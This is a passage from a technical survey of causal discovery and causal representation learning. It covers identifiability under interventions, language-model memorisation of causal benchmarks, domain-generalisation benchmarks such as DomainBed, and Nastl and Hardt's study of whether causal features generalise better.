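*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that the standard light-tunnel graph has 38 variables and 57 arrows. In CausalArena, TabCausal reached an F1 of 0.50 on the light tunnel's observational data, compared with 0.48 for LiNGAM and 0.14 for the random-order baseline. The best score in the wind tunnel was 0.37. Knowing the physics makes the reference graphs more trustworthy, but they are still hard to recover from data. On a smaller problem with eight of the light tunnel's variables, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports far fewer errors for its own method than for competing methods.

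On the light tunnel data, the ranking of methods also depends on the score. With interventional data, GIES found 72% of the true arrows but added so many false ones that its SHD was 71. IGSP found none of the true arrows but had a better SHD of 57, the same as a graph with no arrows. GIES had the better F1, at 0.53 against 0.

### Language models as a source of causal direction

A language model can propose a causal graph from the variables' names alone. Given "smoking" and "lung cancer", it can choose the right direction because its training text says that smoking causes lung cancer. It may also have memorised the benchmark used to test it.

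*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had memorised five published networks by asking it to list their arrows from the networks' names alone. For Asia, a standard network about lung disease, the list was almost perfect, leaving out only an artificial variable that combines two diagnoses. The model showed little or no memory of the other four. A high score on Asia is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out causal directions. Larger models may have memorised more.

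A language model that cannot recite a benchmark's graph may still be applying known causal relations rather than discovering new ones. *DMCD* (2026) combines a language model's reading of variable descriptions with statistical tests. The paper checked for memorisation by asking the language model to complete sentences from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and to identify data sets from their descriptions. It found no sign that the model had memorised the graphs, and concluded that the model relied on the meaning of the descriptions. The paper acknowledges that variable names alone can carry strong hints. For example, a model that has learned that opening a valve increases flow can use that relation to orient the arrow in a plant it has never encountered.

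The same problem would arise with the company data, where the annotators labelled pairs according to known accounting mechanisms. A language model that had learned accounting could reproduce many of those labels without learning anything from the 2,901 companies.

*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well several language models could predict the accuracy of causal discovery algorithms on given data sets. The average distance between different models' predictions was 50 on well-known benchmarks and 131 on new synthetic data, which suggests that the models relied partly on published results.

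None of these probes tests whether a language model can infer a new causal relation. Such a test would require a causal question that was still open when the model was trained and that an experiment has since settled.

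## Learning causal variables from images and other raw data

PC, GES and the pretrained discovery models all start from a table with one column per causal variable, which images and other raw data don't have. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the variables and their graph from raw data. It assumes that hidden variables $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ follow a structural causal model and that an unknown function $f$ turns them into the observations, $X = f(Z)$.

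IRM also learns a representation from pixels, but only to predict a label. Its representation can mix several causes into one number if doing so doesn't make the prediction less accurate.

### Two Gaussian variables and a rotation

Suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe them only after an unknown rotation. Any attempt to undo the rotation gives some pair

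$$U = \cos\theta\, Z_1 + \sin\theta\, Z_2, \qquad V = -\sin\theta\, Z_1 + \cos\theta\, Z_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the remaining error in the angle. Both $U$ and $V$ have variance $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, and their covariance is 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $(U, V)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_1, Z_2)$ for every $\theta$. No amount of data can reveal the right angle.

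Now let an intervention raise the variance of $Z_1$ from 1 to 4. In the new environment,

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = 1 + 3\cos^2\theta, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(U, V) = -3\sin\theta\cos\theta.$$

At $\theta = 45°$, for example, the covariance is $-1.5$. If the recovered variables must be independent in both environments, $\theta$ has to be a multiple of 90°. At 90°, $U$ is $Z_2$ and $V$ is $-Z_1$. The variables are therefore recoverable, except for their order and signs.

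This conclusion depends on assuming that the hidden variables are independent. Without that assumption, $W_1 = Z_1$ and $W_2 = Z_1 + Z_2$ fit just as well. They follow the causal model $W_2 := W_1 + N$, where $N = Z_2$, the intervention changes only the mechanism of $W_1$, and the observations are still a linear mixture of $W_1$ and $W_2$. The two models differ in what the second variable is and in whether the first variable affects it.

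### One intervention per variable

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a similar pair of indistinguishable models and work out how many interventions would rule out such cases. They assume a linear causal model with $d$ hidden variables, observed through an unknown linear mixture that loses no information. They prove that data from one intervention on each variable, along with data from the undisturbed system, determines the graph and the variables up to order and scale. With fewer than $d$ interventions, some models remain indistinguishable. The analyst does not need to know which variable each intervention affected, but each intervention must be perfect, meaning that it cuts the variable off from its causes.

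Two Gaussian variables with $Z_2 := aZ_1 + N_2$ show how this works. Up to a constant, minus twice the log density is

$$\frac{z_1^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(z_2 - a z_1)^2}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

An intervention on $Z_1$ changes only the first term, so the difference between the two environments is a multiple of $z_1^2$. Since $z_1$ is a linear combination of the observations, this difference determines the combination up to sign and scale. A perfect intervention on $Z_2$ replaces the second term with a multiple of $z_2^2$. Subtracting the $z_1$ term, which this intervention does not affect, then determines $z_2$ in the same way.

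If the second intervention is soft and only changes $a$ to $a'$, the new term is a multiple of $(z_2 - a'z_1)^2$. We can then add any multiple of $Z_1$ to $Z_2$, adjust $a$ and $a'$ to match, and fit the data equally well. Squires and colleagues prove that, in general, soft interventions identify only which variables are ancestors of which.

Squires and colleagues describe a possible application in which a cell is exposed to a series of small molecules, and the hidden variables are protein concentrations and other parts of the cell's internal state. The theorem would require each molecule to completely disrupt exactly one mechanism. They do not expect all molecules to be so selective and suggest filtering for those that are.

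### Side information for nonlinear mixtures

For linear mixtures of independent variables, non-Gaussian distributions can take the place of interventions, as they do in LiNGAM. They do not help when the mixture is nonlinear, as it is in a photograph of several objects. Given two independent variables, we could convert each to a Gaussian one through its percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert back. The result would be a different pair of independent variables with the same distribution.

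*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes the usual response, which is to look for extra assumptions or side information that make the problem solvable. The table groups the main results by the data they need.

| Data | What the results rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each observation | The hidden variables are independent given the label | Recordings marked with the time of day |
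| Paired observations before and after a change | Unaffected variables keep their exact values | Two photographs of one eye in different light |
| One intervention per variable | Variables not downstream of the target keep their distribution | Drugs that each disrupt one process |
| Two interventions per variable | Both change the same variable | Two doses of each drug |
| Time series with interventions | Unaffected variables follow their usual dynamics | A robot pushed at known times |
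| Several prediction tasks | Some tasks depend on the same variables | Several diagnoses from one scan |

General shifts between environments can also serve as side information. According to Montagna and Locatello, the number of environments needed to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture grows in proportion to the number of sources. Two auxiliary environments are enough in their own theorem because it assumes that the graph has no cycles and that each observed variable is itself a causal variable, which is not true of pixels.

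### Matching the representation to known invariances

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that most of these results share one principle, which need not involve causality. Part of the representation must preserve a known invariance and keep all the information about the hidden variables that have it. In the Gaussian example, the intervention on $Z_1$ does not change the distribution of $Z_2$. The variance of $U$ stays at 1 only if $\cos\theta = 0$, so requiring the distribution of $U$ to stay the same selects $Z_2$ or $-Z_2$. The information requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as a representation that is always zero.

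Their main theorem assumes that each observation is a smooth, invertible function of the hidden variables and that the analyst knows which observations share an invariance. It also assumes that the invariance fails for any representation that depends on a variable outside the invariant group. Under these assumptions, a representation that meets both requirements recovers each invariant group as a block, with no information from other variables.

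How the variables combine within a block remains ambiguous. Suppose two photographs show the same object at the same position and size but in different light. The representation must exclude the lighting, but it may contain position and size separately or their sum and difference. Another pair of photographs in which only the size stays the same would isolate size as its own block.

Variables without any invariance generally cannot be recovered, but they may be if they are independent of the recovered block and the representation keeps all the information in the observations. This is why the Gaussian example also recovers $Z_1$, even though its distribution changes.

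Yao and colleagues show that 30 published identifiability results follow from their theorem. The theorem does not directly cover a line of work that adapts proofs from the setting with auxiliary labels.

To test whether the intervention has to be causal, they simulated a chain $Z_1 \to Z_2 \to Z_3$ and replaced $Z_2$ with unrelated random values, while $Z_3$ continued to depend on the old ones. No intervention on the chain could do this, because changing $Z_2$ would also change $Z_3$. But the joint distribution of $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ stayed the same, and a network trained to preserve it recovered $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ as a block. The block explained 86% of the variance in $Z_1$, 87% in $Z_3$ and 7% in $Z_2$. Finding the arrows between the recovered variables still requires causal assumptions.

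Recovering blocks also requires less of the interventions. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list six conditions behind the results that recover individual variables from general nonlinear mixtures:

- each intervention changes one variable;
- it cuts that variable off from its causes;
- interventions come in matched pairs;
- the two interventions in a pair differ enough almost everywhere;
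- samples are independent;
- the number of hidden variables is known.

They replace the first four with two conditions on the whole set of interventions. The intervened variables must include all of their own parents, and the changes in the gradient of the log density must together span as many directions as there are intervened variables. The theory then guarantees that the method recovers the intervened variables as a block. For example, if every experiment disturbs a robot's shoulder and elbow together, the method may recover the pair without separating them.

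Acartürk and colleagues then tried the approach on images and videos of a simulated robot, where successive frames are not independent and the number of hidden variables is uncertain. They report that the representation kept significant information about the intervened block, although the experiment violated the theorem's assumptions.

### Speed of adaptation as a training signal

If the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is right, a model with the correct variables and arrows should have little to relearn after most changes. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the speed of relearning to find the causal structure.

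Suppose $A$ causes $B$ and each takes $N$ values. A causal model stores $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$, and a reversed model stores $P(B)$ and $P(A \mid B)$. Both fit the original data equally well. If only $P(A)$ changes, the causal model has to relearn $N - 1$ parameters, but the reversed model has to relearn all $N^2 - 1$. With $N = 10$, that is 9 parameters against 99. In the causal model, $P(B \mid A)$ is already optimal, so its average gradient is zero.

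In 10,000 simulated changes with $N = 10$, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared, because both models can represent the new distribution.

To turn this into a learning algorithm, Bengio and colleagues store the current belief in $A \to B$ as a probability $\sigma(\gamma)$. After each change, they compute the likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ that each model gave to the new examples while adapting, and take a gradient step on

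$$-\log\big[\sigma(\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{A \to B} + (1 - \sigma(\gamma))\,\mathcal{L}_{B \to A}\big].$$

This moves the belief toward the model that predicted the examples better. Starting from 0.5, it converged to 1 within 500 changes.

Bengio and colleagues also used the signal to find the variables themselves. They rotated $A$ and $B$ by 45°, so that each observed number was an equal mixture of the two, and trained an encoder, which was a second rotation, along with $\gamma$. The encoder's only parameter was its angle, which converged to one of the two values that separate $A$ from $B$. They describe the experiment as a first step.

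### When the wrong direction adapts faster

In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out that counting parameters does not prove that a model adapts faster. The usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent depend on the squared distance between the old parameters and the new optimum, not on how many parameters need to change. They prove that for an intervention on a cause with $K$ values, this distance is at least $K$ times larger for the reversed model than for the causal one. For interventions on the effect, either model can have the shorter distance.

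To illustrate both cases, suppose exposure is a fair coin flip and illness matches exposure 90% of the time. The table gives each model's squared distance in log-odds.

| Intervention | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of people are exposed | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 80% of people fall ill, whatever their exposure | 13.5 | 11.6 |

In the second row, two probabilities change in the causal model and three change in the reversed model. But the largest change is in the causal model, where the risk of illness among the unexposed rises from 10% to 80%. In the reversed model, the probabilities of exposure move from 90% and 10% to 50%, and the overall risk of illness rises from 50% to 80%.

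Le Priol and colleagues simulated variables with 20 values, generating the distributions the same way Bengio and colleagues had. The causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model did after interventions on the effect. The causal model was still faster on average when the two kinds of intervention were equally common. However, this way of generating distributions makes the effect's values more evenly distributed than the cause's, so the causal direction can be detected without any intervention. With a symmetric way of generating them, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect.

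*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), which compared causal models with other modular and non-modular models, also found that causal models adapt only slightly faster than other modular ones. For variables that are already observed, *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* scores each graph by how few of its mechanisms change, instead of measuring adaptation speed.

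### Tests on a real optical system

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on the light tunnel. The hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarisers. The researchers set these variables, so they could generate values that fit each method's assumptions and compare them with the method's results. The only part they did not control was how the tunnel turned the settings into images and sensor readings. They repeated the tests with a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

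The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, uses one intervention per variable. Its mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between each learned variable and the true variable matched to it, was 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. The inferred graph had 2 errors on simulated images. On real images it had an average of 7.6 errors, and the five training runs gave very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the flickering light source and the camera, since the method's implementation assumes a noise-free mixture.

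CITRIS, a method for time series, was given information on which variable each intervention changed. Its learned variables explained only 9% of the variance of the matching true variables on real data and 12% on simulated data, so noise cannot be the main reason for its failure.

The third method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the three colours from images and light-sensor readings. It failed to recover the polariser angles from images and angle-sensor readings, although those readings follow the angles almost perfectly. A network of the same design, trained with the correct answers, could infer the angles from the images, so the images did contain the necessary information.

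Gamella and colleagues chose methods whose code was available. They searched widely over training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule out that other network designs would have done better. A method that passed this test could still fail elsewhere, because the tunnel is much simpler than most systems of interest.

Yao and colleagues had a more encouraging result on real videos of ants. They estimated how exposure to a chemical affects grooming, using a network that classifies each frame as grooming or not. Errors that differ between treated and untreated ants bias the estimate. Adding the V-REx penalty, which equalises the error across videos, reduced the average bias from about 100% of the true effect to 20% for one of two ways of choosing which frames to label. Strengthening the penalty eventually made the predictions worse. The result does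 not show that a method recovered causal variables.

Much of the testing still relies on simulation. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from simulated scenes, including robots and traffic. Every causal variable is recorded, which is why *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses this benchmark.

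### Small violations and misleading scores

The light-tunnel results show that a little noise can make a method fail if its theory assumes there is none. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) explains that the theorems can be just as sensitive to their assumptions. Some guarantee that the variables can be identified if the functions involved are analytic, meaning that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. The same guarantee can fail for functions that are only smooth, although data could hardly distinguish the two. The paper proves that the variables can be approximately recovered under one kind of small violation of the assumptions, but such results are still rare.

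The scores can also be high when the encoder has not separated the variables. For example, an encoder that outputs $Z_1 + 0.5Z_2$ and $Z_2 + 0.5Z_1$ mixes the two variables, but its mean correlation coefficient is 0.89 if $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent with equal variance, and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. The contrastive method's score of 0.891 on simulated images therefore does not rule out substantial mixing.

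Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the common scores on artificial encoders with known faults. The mean correlation coefficient rose as high as 0.97 for encoders that mixed correlated variables. The DCI disentanglement score indicated perfect separation after an encoder had lost nine of ten variables. The share of variance explained by a linear prediction handled correlated variables, but any invertible linear mixture receives the maximum score.

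More than one set of variables may also be correct. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor whose resistance depends on temperature. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all measurable, but Ohm's law and the temperature relation leave only two free to vary. One network might learn temperature and current, and another might learn resistance and voltage. Each pair determines all four quantities, so the choice between them depends on what the representation is for.

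## Whether causal predictors generalise better in practice

The theory compares predictors under shifts that interventions could produce. Under the shifts that researchers find in real data, causal predictors have not done better than other predictors on most public benchmarks.

### Image benchmarks

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for predicting in new environments, but had tested them with different networks, data sets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, under the same conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image data sets, including Colored MNIST, PACS, and Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at different locations.

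*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. It also compared three ways of choosing among the settings, since in practice nobody can tune a model on an environment that hasn't appeared yet. The table gives average test accuracy.

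| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best algorithm | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from all training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

CORAL and MMD match the distribution of features across environments. No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules for choosing settings. IRM had a higher average than ERM only when the settings were chosen using data from the test environment, and that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% under that rule and ERM averaged 70.7%.

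ERM also beat the best published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list such results. They credit a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that some competing methods might outperform ERM with the same treatment.

Later comparisons have mostly given similar results. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods do about as well as ERM on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, although its own causally motivated method improved on ERM on almost all the data sets. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), also causally motivated, was competitive on average and had the best accuracy in the worst environment, a measure closer to what the theory guarantees. The developers of both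 methods ran the comparisons themselves.

### Choosing the causal features by hand

IRM can fail to find an invariant predictor because of limitations in the method itself, so its results do not settle whether causal features would help if they were already known. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The features have plain meanings, such as age or occupation, so Nastl and Hardt could judge which were causal using published research and, for intensive care, a doctor's advice.

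A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may influence them too. Five tasks also had features classed as anticausal, which the target almost certainly influences.

For each set of features, they trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and IRM. They tuned each kind with 50 trials on data from the training environments, then tested it in a new environment. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

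Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

In seven tasks, models trained on all features lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than models trained on only causal features. The causal models lost less in one task, predicting hospital mortality, but they did so by predicting the most common label.

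### Predicting diabetes

In one task, the models are trained on white respondents to an American health survey to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, then tested on respondents of other races. The data cover 1.4 million people and 25 features.

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, sex, marital status, ever having smoked 100 cigarettes |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Income, body mass index, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
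| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, survey year |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance is anticausal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

In Nastl and Hardt's charts, accuracy in predicting diabetes ranges from about 87.2% to 87.8% for white respondents and from about 82.5% to 83.5% for other respondents. Models using all features were the most accurate in both groups. The ranges are narrow because most people do not have diabetes, so predicting "no" for everyone is already right most of the time. Even the best models reach only about 55% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for people with and without diabetes. Giving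 the same answer for everyone scores 50%.

Predicting "no" for everyone also loses 4.7 points of accuracy between the two groups, because diabetes is more common in the second. In the poverty task, a constant prediction loses 21.6 points. A constant predictor is invariant, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model relied on unstable features.

### Invariance methods, discovery algorithms and anticausal features

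Eight of the tasks had enough training environments for methods that look for invariance. Nastl and Hardt tried five of these methods, including IRM and V-REx. None beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. The methods' accuracy was often indistinguishable from that of a model trained on one of the two hand-picked feature sets, which could mean that they had found a causal representation or merely that they predicted poorly.

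The discovery algorithms rarely returned any causes of the target. PC returned parents in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. For diabetes, both returned only high blood pressure, which experts had classified as an effect. A model using blood pressure alone did about as well as one using the four causal features. In the unemployment task, PC returned occupation, which is a plausible cause, and whether the person had worked in the past week, which is a consequence of being unemployed.

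In all five tasks, anticausal features alone predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding them to the causal features raised accuracy in the new environment in all five.

Part of the explanation may be that a change in predicted probability affects accuracy only if it crosses 50%. Suppose 13% of people have a disease, and two signs are each three times as likely in people who have it, independently of each other. One sign raises the probability to 31%, so the best guess is still "no" and the sign adds nothing to accuracy. Both signs together raise it to 57%, so the best guess becomes "yes".

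### Missing causes

The argument for predicting from a target's causal parents requires including all of them, but the causal sets in this study are incomplete by design. The diabetes task has no feature for age or family history, both well-known risk factors. Age also raises blood pressure, so blood pressure may improve the predictions partly because it is a proxy for age.

Nastl and Hardt found other likely stand-ins by removing features one at a time. Removing either marital status or employer-provided insurance made income predictions in the new region worse. Sepsis predictions got worse without the hospital's identity, which may reflect differences between hospitals' patients.

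The arguably causal sets should contain more of the true parents than the small causal sets, and they did better, which fits the explanation. But they never did better than using all features, so either important parents went unrecorded or something else also affected the results. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) replies to the study that a set of recorded causes is not the same as the full set of causes, and that the theory's guarantees apply only to the full set. This defends the theory but doesn't help anyone choosing features for a real model, who will usually have an incomplete list too.

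### Mild shifts

In the running example, the laboratory's noise had to grow twelvefold before the causal predictor became the better one. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations with shifts of up to ten standard deviations of the noise. They report that predictors using all features did best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anticausal features, in which case predictors using only the causal features did better.

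Machlanski and colleagues argue that the real shifts affected non-causal features too mildly to give causal ones an advantage. In three tasks where causal features had lost by a wide margin, they examined how much each feature's relation to the target had changed. It had barely changed for many non-causal features, and had changed the most for several features classed as causal, such as place of birth in the income task.

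They also simulated a target

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ holds the non-causal ones. With $s = 1$ in training, using all features was better when $s$ stayed at 1 and worse when it became $-1$. The break-even point is easy to work out if $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent. Let $v$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r}$. The extra squared error is $(1-s)^2v$ with all features and $s^2v$ with $x$ alone, so the causal predictor wins only once $s$ falls below one half. (Read as a structural equation, the formula makes $\mathbf{r}$ a cause of $y$, so a change in $s$ is really a change in the target's mechanism. The arithmetic is the same.)

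Nastl and Hardt offer a related explanation. If the environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, and every combination occurs in all of them, the best classifier for one environment is the best for all. A flexible model with enough data will come close to it. This is covariate shift, for which ERM is already adequate. The explanation would not cover a disease that becomes more common for unrecorded reasons, because that changes the right prediction for a given patient.

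### Changes in the target's own mechanism

The causal parents also lose their advantage if the environment affects the target directly, which is likely given how these environments were defined. In the hypertension task, models are trained on people of normal weight or below and tested on people who are overweight or obese. Obesity raises blood pressure, and body mass index is not among the features. In the public insurance task, the environments are people without a disability and people with one, and disability can itself qualify a person for coverage. This kind of shift makes every predictor less accurate and removes the reason to expect a smaller drop for the causal one.

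Invariant causal prediction gives some direct evidence. Nastl and Hardt were able to apply it to six tasks, and in four of them it rejected every set of features. If the true parents had been recorded and the mechanism had stayed the same, the set of true parents should usually not have been rejected. The rejections could mean that the mechanism changed, but a missing parent or a badly fitting model could also cause them, and with samples this large even a small misfit is enough.

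The changes in each feature's relation to the target are weaker evidence for the conclusion Machlanski and colleagues draw, that the features were wrongly labelled as causal or that there was hidden confounding. The relation between a target and one of its parents can change just because another parent has shifted, as in the skin-cancer model with two causes.

Nastl and Hardt say none of this would surprise social scientists. Smaller classes, for example, may improve students' results in Tennessee but do much less in California.

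### Weak causal features

The sorting rule favours features determined early in life, such as sex and education, because later events cannot influence them. These features often predict the target poorly, which is why seven of the 16 causal models were close to constant. Those seven models learned too little to show whether what they learned is stable. Machlanski and colleagues add that noisy measurement can make even a strong cause nearly useless for prediction, while an effect may predict the target well.

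In a task about predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, removing a strong causal feature, the skill being tested, raised accuracy in new schools. This was the only task where any subset of features clearly beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between schools. The model may have seen too few questions on some skills to learn their effects.

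### Benchmarks that cannot show a benefit

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) question the benchmarks rather than the methods in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. A test can show that a spurious feature is harmful only if relying on it lowers accuracy in the test environment. On many popular benchmarks, models that do better in the training environments also do better in the test environment, so whatever features the models rely on still improve accuracy there.

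In a version of Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment, and colour predicts it 85% of the time in training. Suppose a model follows colour on a share $\lambda$ of images and shape on the rest. Its training accuracy is $0.75 + 0.10\lambda$. If colour is right 80% of the time in the test environment, test accuracy is $0.75 + 0.05\lambda$, so models with higher training accuracy also have higher test accuracy. If colour is right only 10% of the time, test accuracy is $0.75 - 0.65\lambda$, so the models with the highest training accuracy have the lowest test accuracy. Colour is less reliable than in training in both cases, but models that rely on it do worse than a shape-only model only in the second.

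This fits the evidence well. Colored MNIST, where the designers reversed the correlation, is the DomainBed dataset on which IRM had a large advantage. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the same feature set predicted best both inside and outside the training environments.

The argument also creates a problem for defenders of causal methods. If only benchmarks with a reversal count, causal methods can look good because of how the benchmarks were selected. And if shifts collected from real hospitals and surveys rarely contain a reversal, users may rarely meet one either. That inference depends on whether the public data sets resemble the changes that follow deployment, and there is reason to doubt that they do, since deploying a model often changes how people act.

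Nastl and Hardt describe a case in which researchers built a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, to find patients who could safely stay at home. In the records, patients with asthma had a lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to keep them at home would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

In another case, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 lost much of their accuracy when the hospital replaced its information system in 2008. They held up surprisingly well when experts had grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, for example by combining different ways of recording the same quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. Consistent coding across the two systems could equally explain the result.

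### Selecting the Markov boundary

Proposals for using causal graphs to choose features differ. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), which covers clinical prediction models, describes one proposal to use only the parents of the outcome and another to use its Markov boundary. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that carries all the information about the target. Under faithfulness, it consists of the target's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. In the running example, the boundary includes the laboratory reading, so using it does not protect the model if the laboratory changes.

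Even without any shift, a smaller set of features can improve predictions by reducing noise in the fitted model. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured this on 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples each. For linear regression with Gaussian features, $n$ training samples and residual variance $\sigma^2$, fitting $p$ features that include the whole boundary adds an expected squared error of

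$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, a boundary of 20 features adds 0.02 to the error, while 400 features add 0.67. With 25 features and a million people, roughly the scale of the diabetes task, the increase is about 0.00003, so dropping features could hardly have helped there.

The table shows the median reduction in error from using the true boundary instead of all features. The last two columns show how often boundaries estimated with two standard algorithms beat using all features in tasks with 200 features.

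| Model | Error reduction, true boundary | Wins with Grow-Shrink | Wins with HITON-MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| TabPFN | 12% | 37.4% | 1.1% |
| XGBoost | 4% | 77.9% | 55.8% |

TabPFN is a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and XGBoost builds decision trees. Trees select features as they grow, so selecting features beforehand helps them little. This may be why using all features worked best even in Nastl and Hardt's intensive-care tasks, which have 7,491 features and about 24,000 patients.

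The estimated boundaries did worse than the true one mainly because they left features out. HITON-MB found fewer than half of the boundary features at this size. An unnecessary feature adds a little noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, but omitting a necessary one can cause error that more data won't remove. In the running example at $s = 10$, with 1,000 patients, an irrelevant feature adds about 0.001 to the squared error, while omitting the reading raises it from 0.91 to 10. Wan and colleagues estimate that TabPFN does better with selected features than with all of them only when the selection includes at least about 80% of the boundary.

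The available algorithms also ran out of time where selection would help most. Knowing the true boundary was most valuable with several hundred features or more, but GES finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100, and the other two algorithms stopped at about 200. These results all come from simulations in which the training and test data share a distribution, so they concern estimation error. In that setting, an analyst who keeps only features that are certain to be causes, as Nastl and Hardt did for their strictest set, incurs the larger of the two penalties.

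### A theorem that adaptation requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent that adapts well enough to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

The agent here is a rule that takes a description of a shift and returns a policy. The shifts include every local intervention, which sets a variable to a constant or changes it according to its own value, and every random mixture of such interventions. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward only directly, not through other variables, and that no single policy is optimal under all the shifts. For almost all models that meet these assumptions, the optimal policies determine the causal graph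 and the probabilities of the variables that affect the reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to its shortfall in reward.

The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to refer patients to a specialist without examining them. It gains 1 for referring an ill patient, loses 1 for referring a healthy one and gets 0 otherwise, so it should refer when the probability of illness exceeds one half. Now consider a mixture in which everyone is made ill with probability $q$ and everyone is exposed with probability $1 - q$. If exposure causes illness with probability $p$, the overall probability of illness is $q + (1-q)p$. An agent that starts referring at $q = 0.375$ must be acting as if $p = 0.2$, since $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. Repeating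 this with exposure prevented gives the risk without exposure, and subtracting that from $p$ gives the causal effect.

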